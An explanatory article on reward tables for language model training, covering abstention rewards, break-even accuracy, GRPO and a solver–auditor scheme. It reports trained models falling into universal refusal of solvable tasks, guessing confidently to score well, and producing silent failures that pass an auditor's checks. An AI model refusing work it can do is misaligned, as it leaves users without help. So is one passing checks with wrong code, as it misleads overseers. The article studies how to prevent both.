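# Reward tables for wrong answers and abstention, and how rewarding abstention can produce universal refusal

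## Outcomes, rewards and abstention

A reward table lists the rewards a language model receives during training for each possible outcome of a task. Developers use these tables in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces responses, a checker scores them, and the model shifts towards the kinds of response that scored well. The simplest tables reward only correct answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Other tables penalize wrong answers or reward abstaining, which means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. These tables can cut errors sharply, but some lead to universal refusal, in which the model abstains on nearly every task, including tasks it can do.

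### One task, five outcomes

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A correct function sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. A buggy function returns the upper of the two middle numbers instead of their average. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the correct function returns 2.5 and the buggy one returns 3.

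Now add a second model, an auditor, that reads the function and may write one test for it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train a pair of models in this arrangement. Their solver either writes code or outputs a fixed marker that means "I abstain", which the prompt tells it to do if it cannot produce a reliable solution. Their auditor either writes a single line of code that checks one expected result or declines to flag anything. The researchers also run the solver's code against the benchmark's own tests, which settle whether it was really correct. For the median task, the five outcomes look like this:

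| Outcome | The solver's function | The auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Handles odd and even lists | None, or a test that the function passes |
| Caught failure | Returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Expects 2.5 for that list, so the function fails |
| Silent failure | Returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Expects 2 for 3, 1, 2, so the function passes |
| False positive | Handles odd and even lists | Wrongly expects 2 for 1, 2, 3, 4, so the function fails |
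| Abstention | None | None |

The caught failure and the silent failure contain the same code and differ only in which test the auditor chose, so a reward that depends on being caught depends partly on luck. Agarwal and colleagues can tell a silent failure from a correct answer only because they have tests that the auditor never sees. An ordinary user has no such tests, so the two look the same to them.

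### What the outcomes cost

When a failure is caught, the loss is the time it takes to repair or replace the function. A silent failure leaves a faulty function in use. If the median function feeds a salary report, the report is wrong until somebody happens to recompute a figure by hand, and by then other code may depend on the function.

Recent work on coding agents (models that edit and run code over many steps) suggests that low-effort ways of noticing a silent failure work badly. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which agents extend software stage by stage, the agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Even when the agents' own tests targeted every criterion of the task, the code passed the benchmark's hidden tests in only 54.9% of cases. One reason is that agents test the wrong thing. According to *Benchmarking Coding Agents under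 Evolving Requirements* (2026), in 75.3% of failed runs the agent either skipped the check that mattered or tested a helper or stand-in instead of what the user would run. That figure covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often a skipped check leads to failure.

Running the model again may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared five wrong patches from the same model for the same task and found them nearly identical, so a user who compared repeated runs would see them agree and feel reassured. Asking another model is better but far from safe, because on about half of the tasks where at least one of GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently, both did. Silent failures can also leave security holes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 confirmed silent failures in agents' code, and in the most common kind the agent made cosmetic changes, such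 as renaming variables, and left the vulnerable call in place.

A silent failure isn't always worse than other outcomes. For example, a wrong median in a throwaway script may harm nobody. Agarwal and colleagues rank silent failures below every other outcome, but they present this ranking as one reasonable set of preferences. They also penalize false positives, because each one triggers a review of work that was fine.

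Abstention does less harm than a hidden bug, but it still leaves the user without a function. How much that matters depends on whether the model would have solved the task. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on their best-trained solver by blocking the abstention marker, which forced the model to attempt everything. On the held-out tasks where it would normally have abstained, 86% of its forced answers failed, compared with 58% across all the tasks. The solver was therefore mostly abstaining on tasks it would have failed, though roughly one abstention in seven lost a correct solution. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, 99% of the forced answers failed, so abstaining there lost almost no correct solutions.

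Training a model to abstain can cause a much larger loss of correct answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried R-Tuning, an existing method that does not use reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, where none was correct, taught the model to say "I don't know". On average over four question-answering benchmarks, without access to retrieved documents, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B went from 61.4% wrong answers to 11.3%, but its correct answers also fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

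### How training turns rewards into behaviour

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the standard recipe for training models to reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares each response with a known right answer and pays 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The model samples several responses to a prompt.
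2. The checker gives each response its reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that responses above a baseline become more probable and responses below it become less probable.

In this field, "incentives" is shorthand for the third step. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour incentivised when the training signal makes it more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

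The baseline matters a great deal for abstention. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt. The distance of a response from that baseline is its advantage, and it sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

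$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. If all the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero and training learns nothing from that prompt. Implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose eight responses to the median task are two correct functions, five buggy ones and one abstention. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for the rest, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct function gets an advantage of about +1.73, while each buggy function and the abstention get about −0.58. Damani and colleagues object that binary rewards treat abstaining and being wrong alike. Under such a table, an abstention's reward is never above its group's average, and equals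 it only when no response in the group is correct.

Wei and colleagues use a smaller example to show what a third reward value changes. The model gives two responses to a question, one an abstention and the other a wrong answer. If both earn −1, both advantages are zero. If the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. Training then pushes the model towards abstaining on that question. In GRPO, the effect of a zero reward therefore depends on the other rewards in the group.

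Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages in this formula. Only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, so giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one has the same effect in GRPO as giving 1 and 0.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often sample more responses per prompt than with other algorithms because each response is compared only with others from the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Agarwal and colleagues used eight. A rare behaviour may not appear in a group of eight, and training on that prompt then includes no direct evidence about it.

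The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training. In GRPO the penalty is part of the training objective, alongside the advantages, and a coefficient sets its weight (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Many later projects drop it. Damani and colleagues trained without one, *AgentMath* omits it to encourage exploration, and Agarwal and colleagues set the coefficient to zero. GRPO also clips each update, which limits how much a single step can gain by changing a response's probability, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. Training without a KL penalty therefore leaves less to keep the model close to its original behaviour if the rewards start to favour abstaining on every question.

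### Coverage, attempted pass rate and hallucination rate

Researchers need more than one number to describe a model that can abstain. Coverage is the share of tasks the model attempts. The attempted pass rate is the share of those attempts that are correct. The hallucination rate is the share of all tasks on which the model gives a wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues exclude responses that hit the length limit from the attempted pass rate, because a cut-off answer is neither a real attempt nor an abstention.

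A hypothetical model faces 100 tasks, solves 42, gets 28 wrong and abstains on 30. Its coverage is 70%. Its attempted pass rate is 42 out of 70, or 60%, and its hallucination rate is 28 out of 100, or 28%. If the auditor catches 18 of the 28 errors, the silent-failure rate is 10%. The table compares this model with three more cautious versions.

| Behaviour on 100 invented tasks | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Attempted pass rate | Hallucination rate |
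|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42 | 28 | 30 | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| Drops half its attempts at random | 21 | 14 | 65 | 35% | 60% | 14% |
| Drops 20 wrong attempts and 2 correct ones | 40 | 8 | 52 | 48% | 83% | 8% |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | Undefined | 0% |

In the second row, the hallucination rate halves but the attempted pass rate does not change, so the model has no skill at telling good answers from bad. Only the third row shows a model that abstains on the right tasks. The model in the last row never answers, so its hallucination rate is zero. This happened in one diagnostic run by Agarwal and colleagues, where the trained model abstained on all 400 of its LiveCodeBench tasks, scoring a hallucination rate of zero and solving nothing. A drop in hallucination rate is weak evidence of improvement on its own, and should be reported with coverage and the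 number of correct answers.

These counts exclude refusals on grounds of harm. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be able to answer correctly, whereas abstention concerns answers that may be wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, treats the two separately, with clarifying uncertainty under honesty and dangerous information under its own rule. The wording of a response does not always show whether it is an abstention or a harm refusal. Under the Model Spec, if a plain answer or even an open refusal would give away restricted information, the assistant should respond as if it lacked the information. Counting every "I don't know" as an abstention would therefore wrongly include these responses.

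### Reward and principal value

A reward table steers training and need not record what the people overseeing the training want. Agarwal and colleagues call those people the principal, and call the score the principal gives an outcome its principal value. An outcome's reward and principal value can even have opposite signs. In their coding experiments, a caught failure has positive principal value because the check worked, but the default reward table penalises the solver for it because training should make errors rarer. The researchers judge a reward table by the principal value of the behaviour it produces.

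Wei and colleagues score their models with a weighted sum that serves a similar purpose. It is the percentage of correct answers, minus the percentage of wrong ones, plus a weight times the percentage of abstentions. At their default weight of zero, the four models in the table above score 14, 7, 32 and 0, and the one that abstains on everything comes last. At a weight of 0.4, that model scores 40, ahead of the original model's 26. So a principal who rewards abstention generously can unintentionally prefer universal refusal to a fairly useful model.

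A more common problem is a mismatch between the rewards used in training and the values the principal places on the same outcomes. Every reward table implies a break-even accuracy, the chance of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Nothing in the training process makes this threshold match the one the principal would choose.

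## The accuracy at which answering pays

A model that maximizes its expected reward answers when answering promises more than abstaining. Let p be its chance of being correct, and write r_c, r_a and r_w for the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Answering earns r_c with probability p and r_w the rest of the time, so its expected reward is

$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w$$

Abstaining earns r_a for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

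$$p^* = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when accuracy is above p*, and a lower one when it is below. The formula holds only if r_c is larger than r_w. It also assumes that every wrong answer receives r_w, so if the checker marks some wrong answers as correct and gives them r_c, the accuracy required falls.

Suppose a correct median function earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a buggy function −1. Then p*, the break-even accuracy, is 0.5. If a model has a 60% chance of getting the function right, the expected reward from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should answer. If the chance is 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it should abstain.

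Many reward tables fix the correct answer at 1 and abstention at 0, and vary only the error penalty λ. With r_w = −λ the formula becomes

$$p^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore requires 50% accuracy, a penalty of 3 requires 75% and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. To require an accuracy of t, a developer sets the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply near 100%, from 9 at 90% accuracy to 99 at 99%.

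### Chow's reject rule

The same calculation appears in early work on character-reading machines that could reject uncertain characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the recognition system with the best expected result. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Under this rule, the machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold.

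*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to the ratio (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_c is the cost of a correct classification, w_e the cost of an error and w_r the cost of a rejection. A cost is a negative reward, so the ratio equals (r_c − r_a)/(r_c − r_w), or 1 − p*, which is the largest chance of error at which answering does at least as well as abstaining. If a correct classification costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

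### Two routes to the same threshold

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and then adding a constant k leaves the break-even accuracy unchanged, because k cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{(a r_a + k) - (a r_w + k)}{(a r_c + k) - (a r_w + k)} = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

The threshold depends only on how far r_a lies along the line from r_w to r_c. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious by raising the abstention reward or the error penalty. With rewards of (1, 0, −1) for correct, abstain and wrong, the threshold is 0.5. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 moves the threshold to 0.75, and so does leaving it at 0 and lowering the reward for a wrong answer to −3. The two resulting tables are the same on different scales, since subtracting 0.5 from each number in (1, 0.5, −1) and doubling the results gives (1, 0, −3).

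Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call an error penalty of L "strategically equivalent" to an abstention reward of L/(1 + L) in a table where wrong answers earn 0. They use the abstention form in their instructions to models because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

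The abstention reward can also be used to set the break-even accuracy. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. With these rewards, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of t.

This equivalence holds for a rational agent. It also holds for the advantages in GRPO, which don't change when all rewards are shifted or scaled by the same positive amount, but an algorithm that doesn't rescale rewards would make larger updates under (1, 0, −3) than under (1, 0.5, −1). Trained models can also fail to switch between answering and abstaining at the threshold.

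### Why a ranking is not enough

Most people would rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, but this ranking barely constrains how often a model should answer. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) builds the ranking into its general reject rule as a constraint on the costs. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance also gives only the ranking.

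The table shows a model's expected results on 100 invented tasks, with 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. The model's chance of success is 5% on the hardest group, then 30%, 60%, 80% and 95% on the easier ones. Its confidence on each task equals its chance of success, and it follows the rule.

| Rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) | Break-even accuracy | Attempted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
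| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 80 | 53 | 27 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| (1, 0.5, −1) | 0.75 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With (1, 0, 0), guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has some chance of being right, so the model attempts even the tasks it will nearly always fail. With (1, 1, 0), abstaining gets the same reward as a correct answer, so answering is never better and is equally good only when the model is certain. The four tables in between all satisfy the ranking, but (1, 0.1, 0) produces 27 wrong answers, while (1, 0.9, 0) produces one wrong answer and 34 fewer correct ones.

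Each increase in the threshold loses more correct answers per error removed than the last. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 removes 19 errors and loses one correct answer, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 removes four errors and loses 16 correct answers. Which of these trades is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the ranking doesn't reflect.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain when the threshold is 0.1. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a different setting, where an algorithm decides whether to treat a patient. The reward for abstaining there is the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. On a yes/no question scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a bonus of 0.1 would put the threshold at 0.6.

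### How ordinary scoring teaches guessing

Most tests of language models use the first row of the table, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and on three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Guessing is sensible under this scoring because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

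They also prove in general that abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is about which response is correct. If there is a finite list of plausible responses and one of them is correct, at least one must have a positive chance of scoring, while every abstention scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains made-up claims.

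OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, despite making nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining on everything.

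The argument is that benchmark scores, though not training rewards themselves, shape a model's behaviour indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and the model to release. Training with rewards of 1 and 0 shapes behaviour directly.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question in existing benchmarks. The added text tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They suggest values of t such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, and the 2026 paper gives 3. With t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess.

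Some exams have used similar scoring rules, penalizing wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. They include India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rule, so they can work out when to guess.

If the penalty for wrong answers, and therefore the threshold, is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best when the penalty is high, and one that answers often scores best when it is low. No single model is best at every penalty unless it is always correct. If the question states the threshold, one model can adjust how often it answers and do well at every threshold. Researchers can then check whether its error rate falls as the threshold rises.

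Kalai and colleagues tested the effect in 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's plain answers with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The method looked harmful under ordinary accuracy, where Gemini's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question included a stated penalty equivalent to 1 per error, the method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three models too.

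Stating the penalty in the question also raised the score of GPT-5's plain answers, from 0.05 to 0.18 with a penalty of 1. The researchers did not train any model on these scores, so the experiment shows that stated penalties can make a cautious method win, but not how much models would change if developers optimized for such scores.

### Objections and replies

Rewarding abstention could produce useless models. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, said in comments reported by IBM Think that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. With abstention at 0, such a model scores zero, and a model that answers only where its chance of being right exceeds the threshold scores more. But the model has to recognize those questions. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, the plain answers of all four models in the 2026 test scored below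 zero, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

Larger models and models with web search will still sometimes need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that 1-or-0 scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing reliable. OpenAI adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary users almost never state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a question includes a penalty for errors and still guess freely in conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They suggest using such questions to test whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be, if researchers can agree on scores that fit each context.

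The three categories are also crude. A date that is one day off and an invented drug dose both count as wrong, and a hedged answer fits none of the categories well. Kalai and colleagues concede this, calling their scheme a "false trichotomy", but argue that it at least includes a category for "I don't know", which a right-or-wrong score does not. They do not claim that their thresholds match real harms, which vary with the user and the application, so they settle for penalties that may be arbitrary but are visible to everyone.

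Changing the benchmarks does not affect the earliest stage of training, when models learn to predict text. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM Think that developers could also penalize "I don't know" less at that stage, but that this might reduce overall performance because nobody fully understands why the current method works so well.

### What the rule assumes

The break-even rule assumes that the agent knows its chance of success. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no practical system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. Separate thresholds for each class worked better on remote-sensing images from several sensors.

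The agent doesn't need a precise estimate for every question, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, with a threshold of 0.8 it makes no difference whether the true chance is 0.88 or 0.96. A mistaken estimate changes the decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The expected gain from answering instead of abstaining is

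$$(p - p^*)(r_c - r_w)$$

so a mistake close to the threshold costs little. Under (1, 0, −3), where p* is 0.75, a model that answers with a true chance of 0.7 loses 0.2 on average compared with abstaining. If its true chance is only 0.3, it loses 1.8. Severe overconfidence is therefore much more expensive than a slightly inaccurate estimate.

The rule also assumes that the agent can choose separately for each question. Such an agent answers the easy questions and abstains on the hard ones, because its chance of success varies from question to question. Pan and colleagues object that rewards of (1, 0, −1) treat all questions as equally difficult because the threshold stays at 0.5, but a fixed threshold isn't a problem for this kind of agent.

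A trained model may not be able to choose separately for each task, because the same weights produce all its responses, and training it to abstain on one task can make it more likely to abstain on others. In the invented set of 100 tasks, an agent that chooses separately under (1, 0, −3) attempts 40 tasks and has an expected total reward of 20. The expected total would be −84 for answering all 100 and 0 for abstaining on all 100. An agent that had to treat every task alike would therefore abstain on all of them, including the 20 it had a 95% chance of getting right.

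## Ranking silent failures below caught ones

The break-even formula gives every wrong answer the same reward. Agarwal and colleagues instead split wrong answers in two, according to whether the auditor catches them. They assign these principal values to the five outcomes of their solver–auditor game:

| Outcome | Principal value |
|---|---|
| Correct, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong, caught | 0.5 |
| Abstention | 0.1 |
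| Correct, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong, silent | −1.0 |

In the coding experiments, a response that hits the length limit scores 0, because software can easily spot it.

### How the catch rate moves the threshold

The researchers also say they prefer a caught failure to a silent one, and an abstention to a wrong attempt. The numbers don't always match the second preference, because abstaining is worth more than a silent failure but less than a caught one. Whether a wrong attempt is worse than abstaining therefore depends on how often the auditor catches errors.

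Let κ be the share of wrong attempts that the auditor catches, and suppose that it never flags a correct one. A wrong attempt is then worth 0.5 with probability κ and −1 otherwise, or 1.5κ − 1 on average. Putting this into the break-even formula gives

$$p^* = \frac{0.1 - (1.5\kappa - 1)}{1 - (1.5\kappa - 1)} = \frac{1.1 - 1.5\kappa}{2 - 1.5\kappa}$$

The paper does not calculate these thresholds, but they follow from its table. If the auditor catches nothing, the principal should want an attempt only when the solver has at least a 55% chance of being right. If the auditor catches half the errors, a 28% chance is enough. At catch rates of about 73% or higher, the threshold is zero, and the principal does better with an attempt that is certain to fail than with an abstention.

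One argument for valuing a caught failure at 0.5 is that a failing test shows the solver where its code goes wrong, which could help it repair the code, whereas an abstention gives it nothing to work with. The researchers tried this by returning the auditor's test to the solver and asking for a revision. In the pair trained with their main method, revision fixed 10 solutions and broke 13 that had been correct. A pair trained on simple right-or-wrong rewards did better, fixing 15 and breaking 4. The value of a catch therefore depends on how well the solver can use the test to fix its code, and 0.5 looks generous for the main pair.

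The value for a caught failure makes sense only if the auditor can tell good code from bad. If an auditor flagged every attempt, all wrong attempts would count as caught and score 0.5, while all correct ones would be falsely flagged and score −0.3. The principal would then prefer a solver that is always wrong, even though the auditor's flags would carry no information.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the values are meant as an ordering more than as magnitudes. The ordering alone guarantees that an attempt sure to fail is better than abstaining if failures are caught often enough, but the magnitudes determine how often that is. Lowering the value of a caught failure from 0.5 to 0.2 would keep the ordering but raise the required catch rate from 73% to 92%. The magnitudes also matter in the experiments, because the training procedure averages these values to decide which rewards to use next.

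### Two incentives that work against each other

The catch rate can also change, because the auditor is a trained model too, whose own rewards determine how often it looks for errors. The researchers analyse this using the economics of law enforcement. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a rational offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the chance and severity of punishment. Later work added that enforcers need incentives too.

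In the simplified model, the solver gives an aligned answer (here, a correct one) with probability p_align, and the auditor checks it with probability p_audit. A check always reveals whether the answer is aligned. The solver receives r_M if a check finds a fault and r_A otherwise. It also receives an extra Ω for a misaligned answer, which represents how much earlier training favoured plausible but wrong responses.

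An aligned answer always earns r_A. A misaligned answer earns r_A when the auditor doesn't check and r_M when it does, plus Ω. The difference between the two is the solver's deterrence margin:

$$p_{\text{audit}}(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

When the margin is positive, the solver does better by giving the aligned answer. For example, if r_A = 1, r_M = −1 and Ω = 0.4, the auditor must check more than 20% of answers to deter the solver.

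The auditor earns r_catch for finding a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for a false positive, and pays r_audit for every check. Its margin for checking rather than staying silent is

$$r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}} - p_{\text{align}}(r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}})$$

This margin shrinks as the solver improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to flag by mistake. With r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and r_fp = 0.5, checking lowers the auditor's expected reward once the solver is right more than 60% of the time. But if the auditor stops checking, it no longer deters the solver.

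With these numbers, the two incentives balance when the solver is right 60% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. If the developer punishes the solver harder by setting r_M to −3, each check deters twice as much, so the auditor needs to check only 10% of answers. The solver is still right 60% of the time, because that figure depends only on the auditor's rewards. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. In this model, raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 2 works better, because it raises the solver's accuracy to 76%.

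According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments with people show that harsher punishment reduces inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deters offenders more than it predicts. This is one reason they judge reward tables by what trained models do rather than by the formula.

The model also leaves out abstention and treats correctness as the solver's choice. Raising the penalty does not enable a solver to write a working median function if it couldn't before. But the solver can abstain, and much of the deterrence in the experiments consisted of abstention.

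### Why the rewards change during training

The principal does best when the solver is always right and the auditor rarely needs to check, but neither incentive keeps the pair in that state. Without checks, any positive Ω pulls the solver back towards misaligned answers. The balance point is also unstable, so two models that learn from each other may circle around it or drift away.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards as training proceeds. The models adapt gradually, which gives an outer program time to respond when either one starts to drift. They wrote eight reward profiles in advance, each a full set of rewards for the solver and the auditor. One outer round of training runs as follows:

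1. The controller picks a profile.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed.
3. The auditor trains for 75 steps under the same profile while the solver stays fixed.
4. Both models run on held-out tasks, and the controller records their average principal value.

The controller uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options whose value is uncertain. It keeps a running average of the principal value recorded under each profile, giving older results less weight because a profile's value can change as the models learn. Before each round, it draws a random score for every profile, centred on that profile's average and more widely spread if the profile has little recent data. It then picks the profile with the highest score, which favours profiles that have done well while still trying the others.

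Changing profiles too often seems to hurt. With nearly the same total amount of training, 40 long rounds gave a better final pair than 80 medium ones, and 160 short rounds did worst. The researchers suggest that short rounds end before the models have adapted, so the recorded value is a poor measure of the profile. They ran each schedule only once.

### The reward profiles

The rewards in these profiles differ sharply from the values the principal assigns to the same outcomes. The default profile gives the solver 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for abstaining and −1 for a caught failure. For a silent failure, the solver receives 0.1, the same as for abstaining, although the principal values it at −1.0.

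A higher catch rate therefore makes risky attempts more acceptable under the principal values but more dangerous for the solver under the default training rewards. The next table gives the break-even accuracy for each, again calculated by arithmetic and assuming no false positives.

| Catch rate | Threshold from principal values | Threshold from default training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0 |
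| 25% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.55 |

The thresholds match only at a catch rate of about 42%. The mismatch is worst when the auditor catches nothing. The principal would then want the solver to be most cautious, but the solver has no reason to abstain, because a wrong attempt gets the same reward as an abstention and a correct one gets 1.

Two of the other seven profiles change only the auditor's rewards. One rewards it more for catches and penalizes it less for false positives, while the other does the reverse. The remaining five change the solver's rewards, and one of them, the profile aimed at silent failures, also penalizes the auditor more for missing a bug. The reward for a correct solution is 1 in every profile.

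| Profile | Abstention | Caught failure | Silent failure | Threshold, none caught | Threshold, half caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Medium abstention | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| High abstention | 0.55 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Strict on catches | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Lenient on catches | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Silent-failure penalty | 0.1 | −1 | −0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

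Only two of these profiles penalize the solver for a silent failure. The lenient profile rewards a silent failure more than abstaining, which reverses the principal's ranking. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a profile only has to move the models in a useful direction for a while. For example, if a solver has begun to abstain too much, a period under the lenient profile could lead it to answer more often.

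The controller used the profiles about equally, choosing each one 8 to 11 times over 80 rounds. Its final estimates of their value were also close, all between 0.260 and 0.278. The lenient profile ranked first and the default third. Agarwal and colleagues take the default's high rank as evidence that it is a fair choice for a fixed baseline.

The near-even use also raises a doubt about what the controller contributed, since simply cycling through the eight profiles would have used each of them 10 times. The baselines all keep one set of rewards throughout, so comparing against them can't separate the benefit of choosing profiles well from the benefit of mixing them. The mix also favours abstaining more than the default does. Averaged evenly over the eight profiles, the reward is about 0.17 for an abstention and about 0.01 for a silent failure, whereas the default gives 0.1 for both. A run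 with random rotation and another with the averaged rewards held fixed would help settle the question.

### Results on held-out tasks

Both solver and auditor started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. They trained on about 3,600 Python problems, mostly from a collection called APPS. The researchers compared the adaptive method with three baselines:

- **Fixed default** trains both models under the default profile throughout.
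- **Fixed binary** gives the solver 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The auditor gets 1 for a catch or for leaving a correct solution unflagged.
- **Solver only** trains the solver alone on the same right-or-wrong reward, with the same total number of training steps.

Each method had one run of 80 outer rounds. On 200 held-out tasks with eight attempts at each, the adaptive method cut the solver's hallucination rate from 0.619 to 0.286. None of the baselines improved much on the starting model, finishing at 0.598 for fixed default, 0.608 for fixed binary and 0.622 for solver only. The adaptive solver's attempted pass rate also rose considerably.

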